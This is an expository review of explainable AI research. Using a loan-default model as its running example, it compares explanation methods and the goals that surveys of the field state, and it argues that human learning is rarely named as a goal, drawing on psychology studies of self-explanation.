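# The goals of explainable AI research, and why learning is rarely one of them

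## Explainable AI and the goals an explanation can have

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make the behaviour or outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most current AI systems come from machine learning, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit past data. The resulting model may predict well, but nobody can tell from the numbers why it made a given prediction. The US defence research agency DARPA has worked on this problem since 2016, and its programme defines XAI as techniques that let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) found that definition incomplete because people also want explanations for other purposes, such as checking fairness or looking for causes. They proposed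 calling a system explainable to a particular audience if it gives details or reasons that make its functioning clear to that audience.

Some models, such as a small decision tree that sorts applicants by two or three yes-or-no questions, are readable and need no separate explanation. For other models, researchers use a post-hoc explanation, which an additional method produces after training. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer readable models where feasible, but note that many modern systems, including large language models, have no known readable version. An explanation can be local, covering a single output, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole.

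### One loan model, explained in several ways

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default, that is, fail to repay. They used a public set of 32,581 consumer loan applications, about 22% of which ended in default. The model's eleven inputs include the applicant's age, income and time in their job, the size of the loan and its share of income, the interest rate, any earlier default on record, and a grade from A to G that the lender assigns. The model outputs a probability of default, and the system predicts a default if that probability is above 0.362. Given one applicant who defaulted and one who repaid, the model ranks the defaulter as riskier about 95% of the time. It uses a sixth model to combine the scores of five separate models, so no one can tell by inspection what decided a particular case.

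Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. It is the usual choice in practice, and 71% of the 34 researchers and practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues had used it. SHAP, a popular version, uses a rule from game theory. It starts from the values of typical applicants, swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the predicted probability changes at each step. Since the size of each change depends on which values were swapped in before it, SHAP averages over different orders. Suppose the starting probability is 0.20. Changing the grade to E alone raises it to 0.35, changing the loan's share of income alone raises it to 0.30, and changing both raises it to 0.60. The grade adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its score is 0.225. The loan's share of income gets 0.175 by the same calculation,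 and the two scores add up to the full rise of 0.40.

Eleven inputs can be arranged in about 40 million orders, so the software samples a few. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used 21 inputs and sampled four orders per loan, which took about 440 runs of the model each time. Another method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Pratama and Tseng applied both methods to their model. The two lists of the ten most important inputs had eight in common, but their rankings agreed so weakly that the agreement could be due to chance. An attribution score is therefore an estimate that depends partly on the method used.

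A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ in the input for the output to change. For example, if the applicant had asked for 7,000 instead of 10,000, the model would have predicted repayment. Formally, the counterfactual is the input closest to the real one that gives a different output. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite this as an example of an explanation with a precise objective. But a precise objective does not make the explanation useful, because the smallest change that flips the prediction might be a change to the applicant's age.

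Explanation by example explains an output by pointing to similar cases. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a loan officer who checks an applicant's approval by looking at similar people who also got loans. The demonstration in *AI Explainability 360* (2021) also shows whether the similar customers repaid. Concept-based explanation describes an output in terms of a broader idea that no single input records, such as financial strain. It does this by finding a pattern inside the model that is associated with the idea. This approach is probably more useful for images or text than for eleven columns of loan data, and researchers don't yet agree on what counts as a concept.

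Large language models add another kind of explanation, because they can take in an application as text and write out reasons in ordinary sentences. Researchers call this reasoning chain-of-thought when the model writes it before reaching an answer. AlMarri and colleagues gave loan applications to three small open language models and asked for a probability of repayment followed by a short explanation. They also asked each model whether each input had a positive, negative or neutral effect. All three answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. But in SHAP scores for one of them, Gemma-2-9B, high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. The question was about the input in general, so the answer may have been a textbook fact about lending rather than a description of the model's predictions. Either way, a bank would be wrong to file the answer as an explanation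 of a decision.

Such an answer lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. One test is to plant an answer in the prompt and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In results they review, the reasoning of two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned the planted answer only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. They also cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

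A language model given attribution scores may still misreport them. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four leading scores for an application to turn into prose for a loan officer or applicant. In one case they audited, the text described three of the four factors as raising the risk when, according to the scores, they lowered it. This is one case from one small model, and *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Under strict limits on the output, language models reliably restated a ranking of factors they were given, though they could not consistently reconstruct the ranking when it was not provided.

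### What different people want from the same model

The literature calls the person who receives an explanation the explainee, and the loan model has several. A loan officer wants to know when to rely on the model and when to overrule it. A rejected applicant wants to know why, and perhaps what to change before reapplying. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) treats these as separate purposes, with some explanations meant to educate the applicant and others to help them act. A regulator wants to know whether the bank's reasons satisfy the law, both in this case and across all applicants. An economist may want to find out what drives default and have no interest in any single loan. A trainee officer wants to become good at judging applications, including when the model is unavailable.

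One explanation may have to satisfy several of these people at once. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of the European Union's data protection law, participants took the role of a bank's internal legal consultant and assessed the bank's explanations, which were meant for an ordinary customer. A person's goal also can't always be inferred from their job. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out that a lawyer or an activist may want to contest a decision just as the person it affects does.

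The same SHAP scores can be much more useful to some people than to others. AlMarri and colleagues trained a conventional model for comparison on records from the lending platform LendingClub. Its largest SHAP score was 0.062, more than twice the score of annual income, and belonged to the loan's sub-grade, which is the lender's own rating of the loan. A loan officer can take some comfort from seeing that the model follows the lender's rating, but the applicant has no direct way to change it. A regulator would ask what went into the rating. The economist has found out mainly what the lender already thought, and the trainee has found out that it helps to look at a rating someone else worked out.

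In that model, higher interest rates went with a higher predicted chance of repayment, perhaps because the sub-grade already carried most of the information about risk. The scores may describe the model correctly, but the economist can't conclude from them that charging people more helps them repay.

### Trust and reliance

Papers often describe the loan officer's goal as trust, which has several meanings. Trust is a person's attitude to a system, as distinct from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves that trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) ties both to an explicit contract, such as predicting defaults accurately or not discriminating by race. On this account, a system is trustworthy if it can keep to the contract, and a person trusts it if they believe that it can and accept the risk that it will not. Trust is warranted if it would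 change when the system's trustworthiness changed. An officer who trusts a model because its interface looks good has unwarranted trust, because they would feel just as confident if the model were broken without their knowledge.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, which involves a willingness to accept vulnerability, from reliance, which concerns whether people act on the advice. An officer can distrust the model and still follow it because the bank insists. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. If the model is right about 90 applications in 100, an officer who accepts all 100 recommendations will have a good record, but she will have over-relied ten times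 and shown no ability to tell good advice from bad.

### Stated goal, measured property and use

A paper about the loan model might open with the stated goal of making lending more trustworthy. Its experiments might then measure faithfulness, a property of the explanation, by changing the inputs with the highest scores and checking whether the prediction changes. The explanation's use is what the bank does with the scores. Its engineers may search them for errors in the data, and no loan officer may ever see them.

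Moshkovitz and colleagues provide some evidence of how far these goals differ. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 76% demonstrated or discussed a concrete practical impact and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users. The coding is rough, matching the researchers' own answers in 88% of a sample of 25, and the survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Still, coding error could hardly account for such a wide gap. *Explainability won't save AI*, by Jessica Newman for Brookings, describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations in which most deployments of explanations supported the organisations' own engineers, not users or outsiders.

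Some goals are too broad to test directly. Suresh and colleagues distinguish long-term goals (such as trust in the model), shorter-term objectives (such as complying with regulations or learning about a domain), and immediate tasks (such as judging whether a prediction is reliable). Because one task can serve several objectives, a good result on the task does not show which objective the explanation has advanced, if any.

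Faithfulness also matters more for some goals than for others. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) argue that checking legal compliance requires the true basis of a decision. But they think that when a service robot puzzles someone, an explanation the person will accept may be better than the true one, as long as it fits the robot's behavior. Even readers who dislike that conclusion can agree that a faithfulness score alone does not show whether an explanation has achieved its goal.

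### What counts as learning

Learning here means a lasting change in what a person knows or can do. An officer who uses an explanation to make a better decision but retains nothing has not learned. A learning goal is a gain of this kind that someone has named in advance. The gain can be about the model, as when an officer learns which applications it tends to misjudge; about the task, as when the trainee gets better at judging applications without assistance; or about the world, as when the economist discovers something about why people default.

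*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) offers a notation that helps distinguish understanding a model from understanding its task. Let f(x) be the true outcome for application x and g(x) the model's prediction. A person understands the model if they can predict g(x) for new applications, a test called forward simulation, and understands the task if they can predict f(x). Because f(x) and g(x) differ wherever the model is wrong, a trainee who learned g perfectly would reproduce all of the model's mistakes.

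Chen and colleagues examined 32 papers with experiments on people and knew of no quantitative behavioural measure of understanding unrelated to f, g or the model's errors. Learning about the world therefore has no measure of its own, because a trainee can predict default quite well from the lender's grade without knowing why people default. Their main framework also treats a person's understanding as static. Showing that someone has learned requires a later test without the explanation, since a correct answer given with the explanation on the screen only shows understanding at that moment.

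Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) claim in their position paper, *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, that the goals of XAI range from trustworthiness to regulatory compliance, but that "references to learning goals are scarce". In the same sentence, they credit several works with valuing knowledge discovery, learning about a domain and the inference of causes. These are all forms of learning about the world, so the claim that learning goals are scarce is much easier to defend for learning about the model or the task.

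## Counts of the goals that papers state

Counting the goals that papers state can partly settle whether learning goals are scarce in XAI. Several groups of reviewers have sorted papers on explanation by their stated purposes. None of them was testing this claim, and their lists of purposes differ in length, wording and whether they include learning at all. The share of papers with a learning goal ranges from zero to more than four-fifths, depending on which list one uses and how broadly one interprets it.

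### Purposes in research on advice-giving systems

The best-documented count comes from *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2017), which covers systems that give advice. These are chiefly recommender systems, which suggest films or products, and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists to problems such as medical diagnosis. In August 2016, Nunes and Jannach searched four digital libraries for papers that paired a word such as "explanation" or "justification" with a term for such a system. They found 1,209 papers and kept 217 after reading abstracts and then full texts. The count of purposes covers only the 190 that proposed a technique for generating explanations or presented a tool that gives them. A single researcher analysed each paper and asked a colleague about borderline cases when selecting papers, so nobody knows how often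 two readers would have agreed on a paper's purpose.

Nunes and Jannach began with seven purposes from an earlier survey by Tintarev and Masthoff: transparency (explaining how the system works), effectiveness (helping users make good decisions), trust, persuasiveness (convincing users to try or buy), satisfaction, scrutability (letting users tell the system it is wrong) and efficiency (helping users decide faster). They added education and debugging from older work by Buchanan and Shortliffe on expert systems. Education meant allowing users "to learn something from the system". Without the older work, they might have had no category for papers written to teach users.

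Most of the papers did not state a purpose outright, so the reviewers looked for any sentence that indicated one. A paper's classification may therefore rest on one sentence in its introduction. The reviewers found a single purpose in 124 papers (65%) and none in 21 (11%). Most of the others had several, and one paper stated five.

Transparency was the most common purpose, with about 84 papers, followed by effectiveness with 40, trust with 38 and persuasiveness with 21. Education had about 12, or 6% of the 190, more than scrutability, efficiency or debugging. These counts are sums of the labels in the article's bar chart, which doesn't give totals, so they may be off by a few.

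The same chart breaks the purposes down by decade. Education appears in about five of the 32 papers from the 1980s, three of the 62 from the 1990s, three of the 40 from the 2000s, and one of the 56 from 2010 to mid-2016. Persuasiveness rose from one paper in the 2000s to 13 in the last period. These numbers are so small that coding a couple of papers differently would noticeably change the result for any decade. Still, the drop in education after the 1980s fits a change in the kinds of systems being built. Many of the early ones were medical expert systems, whose users were professionals with a reason to learn the subject. Many later ones recommended films or products, and shops earn more by getting customers to buy than by teaching them.

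Some recommender research still addressed education. One system in the review groups its suggestions so that shoppers can learn the trade-offs between features. Four of the user studies measured how much participants had learned, compared with 29 that asked for opinions in a questionnaire. Only two studies reached a conclusion about education, and their conclusions differed.

The review's scope probably lowers its figure for education. Nunes and Jannach left out explanations that only give background knowledge about a subject, unconnected to the decision at hand. That was reasonable for a study of advice, but a tutor would often give such explanations. They also left out visualisations made for data scientists, which excluded some of the work in which people study a model to learn about the world. So 6% is a fair estimate for explanations that accompany advice, but it is probably too low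 for explanations in general.

A count like this also treats purposes as alternatives, when one may be a means to another. In some of the papers coded under transparency, the researchers expected transparency to produce trust, so the count of 38 understates how many of them cared about trust. Nunes and Jannach therefore proposed three levels of objective. At the bottom are purposes that an explanation can serve directly, such as transparency or efficiency. These contribute to qualities that users perceive in the system, such as trust or ease of use, which in turn serve the goals of the system's stakeholders. They moved education to this top level and narrowed its definition to giving users the knowledge to make decisions in the system's domain. On that view, showing a loan officer how the model reached its output may help her learn to judge loans, even if the paper mentions only transparency.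 But transparency as the only stated goal gives researchers no reason to test whether she learns this.

### Goals in the 2019 survey of explainable AI

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey includes a table of goals, with references to work aimed at each one. They don't explain beside the table how they chose the references or who assigned them to goals. Counting the entries gives 134 distinct references, about a third of the roughly 400 contributions in the survey. Many appear under more than one goal, so the table has 246 entries, not counting one reference's repeat within a row.

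| Goal | What it means in the survey | References | Share of the 134 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Information about the problem and about relations inside the model | 111 | 83% |
| Transferability | Knowing a model's limits well enough to reuse it or what it contains | 50 | 37% |
| Accessibility | Letting non-technical users take part in improving a model | 31 | 23% |
| Confidence | Checking that the model is stable and robust | 15 | 11% |
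| Fairness | Exposing bias in the model or its data | 14 | 10% |
| Trustworthiness | Confidence that the model will act as intended | 9 | 7% |
| Interactivity | Letting users adjust the model and interact with it | 8 | 6% |
| Causality | Finding relations that may turn out to be causal | 7 | 5% |
| Privacy awareness | Checking what private data a model has captured | 1 | 1% |

Some goals are considered primary or common, but few papers state them. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report that several authors agree that trustworthiness is the primary aim of an explainable model, yet their table lists only nine references for it. They note that papers stating this aim are a small share of recent work. They also call causality a common goal but note that few papers state it explicitly.

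A diagram in the same survey shows what different audiences want from explanations. Its caption names two goals that prevail across them, understanding the model and complying with regulation, but the table has no row for either. Some papers about legal compliance may be counted under causality, confidence, fairness and privacy, where the table lists regulators as an audience. Someone who read only the table could still conclude that nobody in the field explains models in order to comply with the law.

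Learning has no row either, but the largest row, informativeness, could include it. Informativeness combines two kinds of information that matter separately to an explainee: information about the problem the model is solving, such as why people default on loans, and information about the relations inside the model, such as how it uses income or an earlier default. Most of the papers in the row aim to provide the second kind, according to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. Many of those papers extract rules, replacing a complicated model with a short list of if-then statements that behaves in nearly the same way. A loan officer could learn from such a list, but a method can count as informative even if she doesn't remember what it told her.

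Transferability might also include some learning. Part of its definition is that understanding a model's inner relations helps a user reuse that knowledge on another problem, which is close to what teachers mean by transfer. The other part is about reusing the model, which is an engineering matter. The table doesn't separate the two, so dividing the 50 references between them would require going back to the papers.

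The rows also overlap so much that they hardly distinguish one paper from another. Of the 50 references under transferability, 38 are also under informativeness, as are 29 of the 31 under accessibility. Another 45 references, a third of the total, have informativeness as their only goal. Informativeness covers 83% of the papers, so it probably describes what explanation is more than what anyone wants it for. Counting it as learning would make learning the most popular goal in the field, but if a learning goal has to name what a person should know or be able to do afterwards, the table doesn't show that any paper has one.

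### What stakeholders are said to want

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) asked what five groups want from a system: users, developers, people affected by its decisions, those who deploy it, and regulators. Using keyword searches, they found more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that present explainability as necessary for meeting at least one of these wishes. They sorted the wishes under 29 headings, mostly using the papers' own words. When a paper did not make clear who held a wish, they used common sense to assign it to a group.

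Education is one of the 29 headings, with 13 publications. It means learning how to use a system and getting to know its peculiarities, so it covers the loan officer who finds out which applications the model tends to misjudge. It does not obviously cover a trainee who wants to judge applications without the model, and none of the other headings is for learning to do the task oneself. Another heading, science, has 17 publications and means gaining scientific insights from the system, which is what the economist wants. No publication appears under both headings, so 30 publications, well over a quarter of the total, name learning about either the system or the world as a goal.

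Trust is the most common goal in this list, with 78 publications, while legal compliance has 35. Eleven of the 13 publications under education are also under trust, so papers that mention education usually mention a more familiar goal too. Most of the entries are assertions. Of the 78 publications under trust, 67 offer no empirical investigation of whether explanations help, and Langer and colleagues criticize their sources in general for the same reason. A long list of references for a goal shows that many researchers expect explanations to achieve it, but is little evidence that they do.

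Langer and colleagues also warn that papers may use one word for different wishes, or different words for the same wish. Their own table shows how much depends on the coder. It lists the 2019 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues under eight headings, including science, fairness, confidence and privacy, but not under trust or trustworthiness, although trustworthiness is the first goal in that survey's own table. This may be a simple omission, since Langer and colleagues present their list as a set of examples. But the survey defines trustworthiness in a paragraph of its own, and papers that mention a goal in half a sentence must be harder to code.

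In Langer and colleagues' model, an explanation gives someone information, the information improves their understanding of the system, and the better understanding helps satisfy whatever wish they had. This would explain why learning about the system has no heading of its own, since it is a step towards all 29 wishes. The model doesn't require the understanding to last, though, so a regulator who understands a system for long enough to approve it has what she wanted.

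### Learning as a goal in case-based reasoning

In case-based reasoning, a program solves a new problem by finding similar problems from the past and adapting their solutions. Researchers in this field have had learning on their list of goals since 2005. Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt (2008), in *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*, restate the list, which two of them had published with a colleague three years earlier. It has five entries:

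- transparency, or how the system reached its answer
- justification, or why the answer is a good one
- relevance, or why a question that the system asks matters
- conceptualisation, or what the terms mean
- learning, or teaching the user about the subject

Their program, CREEK, supported the goals of transparency, justification and conceptualisation. They had used it experimentally in hospital wards to recognise types of situation. In one example, it matches a situation at 10:02 with one at 10:40 that involves the same person. For transparency, it displays the features that connect the two. For justification, it shows that it rates the times as 95% similar because the recorded times range from about 09:50 to 16:10. For conceptualisation, it lets the user look up what the code SPL8 stands for, which is a nurse. These explanations help someone check the match but would not teach a nurse anything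 about nursing.

Kofod-Petersen and colleagues planned to work on relevance next. They set learning aside because it concerns the user's interest in the real world rather than the system's behaviour, and they thought it mattered mainly for tutoring software. Two of them had helped put learning on the list, so a goal's presence on a list is weak evidence that anyone is working on it, including the people who wrote the list.

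Thirteen years later, a review still listed learning as a goal. *Explainable Case-Based Reasoning* (Schoenborn, Weber and colleagues, 2021) examined 261 documents, mostly from the previous two decades, and kept 52 that offered a well-developed framework or a working system. It gives the goals of explanation in this field as justification, transparency, relevance, context and learning, with context in place of conceptualisation. It does not count how many of the 52 documents pursue each goal. For learning, it cites only the 2005 paper that introduced the list, whereas it cites a 2014 study for justification and a 2020 study for context. One citation per goal is too little to prove that nobody had worked on learning in between, but it suggests that the reviewers did not readily think of a later example. One of them, Jörg Cassens, had helped to write the 2005 list.

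Schoenborn and colleagues also used the names of goals, including "learning", as search terms. In AI research that word nearly always refers to something the machine does. Many of the results for "trust" or "fairness" are likely to be about people, but a search for "learning" returns most papers in the field. Reviews that search for goals by name will therefore tend to miss human learning unless a paper calls it education or teaching.

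### How lists are passed on

Reviewers usually take their categories from earlier work. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adopts the definition of explainability from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues and reuses at least seven of their nine goals under the same names. It treats the goals as qualities of a good explanation and changes the meaning of some. Under informativeness, it mentions only information about the model, such as which part of an image the model relies on. It leaves out information about the problem, which was the part of the goal closest to learning about the world.

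The meaning of "causality" has also become looser. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had warned that a model finds only correlations, which need further testing to show causation. Gomes and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises cars by their wheels, doors and bumpers, and could be extended to find how these parts are arranged in space. They describe this as establishing causality between the features, but spatial arrangement is not a causal relation. A reviewer who counted papers by the names of their goals would count both surveys under causality.

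Papers even differ in what they mean by "goal". *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a classification in which an explanation's goal is the type of question it answers, such as why, why not or what if. An officer who asks why the model rejected an application may want to check it, defend it to the applicant or learn from it, but these would all be the same goal under this classification. The paper also describes a review of 58 articles that sorted the effects of explanations on users into trust, transparency, usability, understandability and fairness. Learning is not among them, though these are effects that researchers looked for, which may differ from the goals they stated.

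| List | Date | Entry for learning | Meaning of the entry, or nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five goals restated by Kofod-Petersen and colleagues | 2005, restated 2008 | Learning | Teaching the user about the subject |
| Nunes and Jannach | 2017 | Education | Learning something from the system |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | 2019 | None | Informativeness, possibly transferability |
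| Schoenborn and colleagues | 2021 | Learning | Teaching the user |
| Langer and colleagues | 2021 | Education; science | Learning to use the system; gaining scientific insight |
| Review of 58 articles described by Zhang and colleagues | By 2025 | None | Understandability |

Learning appears in four of these six lists, so researchers have recognized it as a possible goal. But the lists are not independent. The two from case-based reasoning share an author and an origin, and Nunes and Jannach took education from a list made for expert systems. The entries also mean different things. Only the lists from case-based reasoning and the later taxonomy by Nunes and Jannach clearly refer to a person learning the subject the system deals with.

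Suppose a paper on the loan model aims to help trainee officers judge applications on their own. Nunes and Jannach would presumably have coded its goal as education, and a case-based reasoning researcher would call it learning. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' scheme would probably place it under informativeness, along with most of the field. Langer and colleagues' headings include education and science, but both fit badly, and a coder might choose effectiveness instead. Only two of the four counts would record the paper as being about learning.

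The counts for trust also differ widely. Trust accounts for 20% of the papers in Nunes and Jannach and about three-quarters of the publications in Langer and colleagues, while trustworthiness accounts for 7% of the references in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. Some of the gap comes from sampling, because Langer and colleagues searched for publications that make claims about what stakeholders want, which are likely to mention trust. Some also comes from definitions, since trust and trustworthiness are different things. The counts for transferability vary just as much, with 50 references in the 2019 table and three in Langer and colleagues. None of these percentages can be used as an estimate for XAI as a whole.

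The low counts for education have the same weaknesses, but they are stronger evidence that learning the task is a rare goal than that other kinds of learning are. Learning about the model could be part of transparency, informativeness or understandability, all of which are common goals. Learning about the world has its own heading in Langer and colleagues, with more publications than education. A trainee's ability to do the job without the system has no heading in Langer and colleagues and no row in the 2019 table. In Nunes and Jannach it falls under education, a category that includes everything else a user might learn and still has only about 12 of the 190 papers. Some researchers may have had such trainees in mind and written "transparency" because earlier papers did. A count of stated goals can't detect that. It would take asking the researchers or looking at what they measured.

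## The argument that explanations serve learning, and why papers seldom say so

The claim that learning goals are scarce in XAI is part of a longer argument about what explanations are for. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty wrote their paper for a workshop at the 2023 CHI conference on human-computer interaction and posted it as a preprint in April 2026, so it describes the literature of early 2023. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

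1. Between people, the main function of explanation is to foster learning.
2. Explaining something to someone transfers knowledge to them.
3. Engaging with an AI explanation is therefore a learning activity.
4. Designers should therefore choose and evaluate AI explanations by what people learn from them.

The third step is more cautious in its original wording, which is that engaging with an explanation "can be recast" as learning. That is hard to dispute, but it leaves room for other descriptions. A loan officer who reads a list of SHAP scores may be learning how the model works, but she is also checking a decision. The fourth step follows only if learning matters more than the other things she is doing. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty predict that a focus on learning will bring benefits, such as less over-reliance on AI. Apart from these predictions, the argument depends on the claim about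 how people explain things to each other.

Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, make a stronger claim that doesn't depend on human psychology in this way. They argue that "many, if not all" design goals in XAI can be "productively reinterpreted" as learning goals. Researchers already try to help people predict what a model will do, work out how its output would change with a different input, or see how its parts fit together. Kawakami and colleagues describe these as capabilities a person can acquire. Which capabilities are most useful depends on the job. An engineer debugging the loan model needs to understand its parts, while a loan officer probably gains more from recognising when its output is unreliable.

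Their view also means that an explanation might take longer. Much XAI research tries to inform people instantly and with little effort, but some capabilities may require longer study, or practice with feedback. Kawakami and colleagues give the example of a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff have used a risk-scoring tool since 2016. Through interviews and observation at work, they found that staff had had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool or how to work with it. Staff did not know how to combine the tool's predictions, which were indirect signs of long-term risk, with their own concerns about children's immediate safety, and a list of the factors behind a single score would not have taught them how.

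### Is learning the main function of explanation?

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty base their claim about people largely on the work of the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. In *The structure and function of explanations* (2006), she reviews evidence that explaining affects how people reason about new cases. An explanation connects a fact to a general pattern, and the pattern indicates which features of the fact matter. For example, people who hear that herring and tuna share a disease usually expect to find it in wolffish, which are similar, rather than in dolphins. Fishing experts rely less on similarity. They can suppose that tuna catch the disease by eating infected herring, and that dolphins could catch it the same way.

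This shows that explanation fosters learning, but not that learning is its main function. Lombrozo's review leaves out the communicative side of explanation, which is most relevant to XAI. It also mentions that philosophers and social psychologists have proposed a different function, predicting and controlling the future. In *The Instrumental Value of Explanations*, Lombrozo connects the two functions by arguing that explaining helps people discover and confirm useful theories, which in turn help with prediction and control. On that account, learning is valuable mostly as a means to prediction and control.

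People also explain things to excuse themselves, to persuade or to assign blame. A man who explains to a friend why he is late wants to be forgiven, even if the friend also learns that the buses were delayed. To show that learning is the main function of explanation, researchers would have to compare it with these other uses, and it isn't obvious what they would measure. The experiments on explanation and learning test whether explaining helps people learn, which is easier to determine.

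### What people learn by explaining

An early study of this question, *Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989), looked at how students use worked examples in physics. Textbook examples often show the steps of a solution without the reasons for them. In one, a block hangs from three strings, and the book tells students to treat the knot where the strings meet as the body, without explaining why. In the study, eight students with no college physics studied a mechanics textbook, talked aloud while working through three such examples, and later solved 19 problems.

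The four students who did best on the problems averaged 82%, and the other four averaged 46%. While studying, the better students had made about 16 comments explaining the physics of each example, compared with about four for the others. The number of these comments correlated at 0.76 with success on the problems most like the examples. Before seeing the examples, both groups could state the same number of components of Newton's laws. Both groups also talked roughly equally while solving problems, so the better students weren't simply more talkative.

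This is suggestive, but Chi and colleagues grouped the students by their results and did not assign anyone to explain more. The better students also spent 13 minutes on each example, compared with about seven for the others. Perhaps the more able or motivated students both explained more and scored higher.

Later experiments avoided this problem by prompting some learners to explain the material to themselves and comparing them with learners who were not prompted. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) reports a meta-analysis of these experiments, which Bisra first published with four colleagues in 2018. In one experiment, college students studied pictures of the cardiovascular system. Some had to answer questions such as how the blood vessels work, while others could write notes. The students who had to explain did better on a multiple-choice test.

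The meta-analysis measures effects as g, the difference between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. An effect of 0.55 means the average learner in the prompted group would outscore about 71% of the comparison group, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Effects | Participants | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 69 | 5,917 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
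| Against no additional explanation | 41 | 3,141 | 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Against a supplied explanation | 6 | 573 | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.53 |
| Against another study technique | 7 | 516 | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.48 |
| Prompted group took longer | 16 | 1,336 | 0.72 | 0.49 to 0.96 |
| Both groups took equally long | 5 | 291 | 0.41 | 0.17 to 0.65 |

Prompts to self-explain therefore help in many settings, but part of the benefit may come from spending more time on the material. Bisra describes a 1994 experiment in which Chi and three colleagues had schoolchildren either explain each line of a text or read the whole text twice. The children who explained learned more, but they took almost twice as long. In another experiment, children who used the extra time to practise more mathematics problems did about as well as children who explained. Most studies in the meta-analysis did not report how long each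 group took, so it is unclear how much of the overall effect is due to time. There is also much less evidence that the gains last, at least in mathematics.

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, investigated why explaining helps. They showed people four each of two invented kinds of robot, called glorps and drents. Body shape was the obvious clue, but it was right for only 75% of the robots, because three of the glorps had square bodies and three of the drents had round ones. Foot shape was harder to notice but always worked, because glorps had pointed feet and drents had flat ones. If explaining pushes people to look for patterns that cover every case, those who explain should find the rule about feet more often.

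In the first experiment, 150 people spent 50 seconds on each robot, either explaining why it might belong to its group or describing it. Of the 75 who explained, 26 found the rule about feet, compared with six of the 75 who described. Those who described mentioned feet more often, so paying attention to feet was not enough to find the rule. They also remembered most of the individual robots better. In the second experiment, 48 of 120 people who explained found the rule, compared with 16 of 120 who said aloud whatever they were thinking. In the third, 17 of 60 who explained found it, compared with eight of 60 who studied freely.

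Explaining made people two to four times as likely to find the rule, even though nobody gave them an explanation. But in every version of the task, at least half of those who explained missed the rule, though there were only eight robots and one perfect rule.

### When explaining gets in the way

If explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should hinder learning when a pattern has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, tested this with 240 people who learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two groups. Most of the vehicles in one group were suited to cold climates, and most in the other to warm ones. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so a person could get every answer right by memorising colours. For half of the participants, the climate pattern had two exceptions, which changed from round to round.

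Participants continued until they had sorted all ten vehicles correctly or completed 15 rounds. When there were exceptions, 52% of those who explained never got a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When there were no exceptions, the explainers were slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance.

In the second experiment, 164 people tried to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted giving, either perfectly or with exceptions. Some participants explained each person's behaviour as they learned it, while others only expected to explain it later. When there were exceptions, explaining increased errors by about half a standard deviation. The extra errors were mainly on the exceptions, and they persisted into the last round even though participants had seen the correct answers each time.

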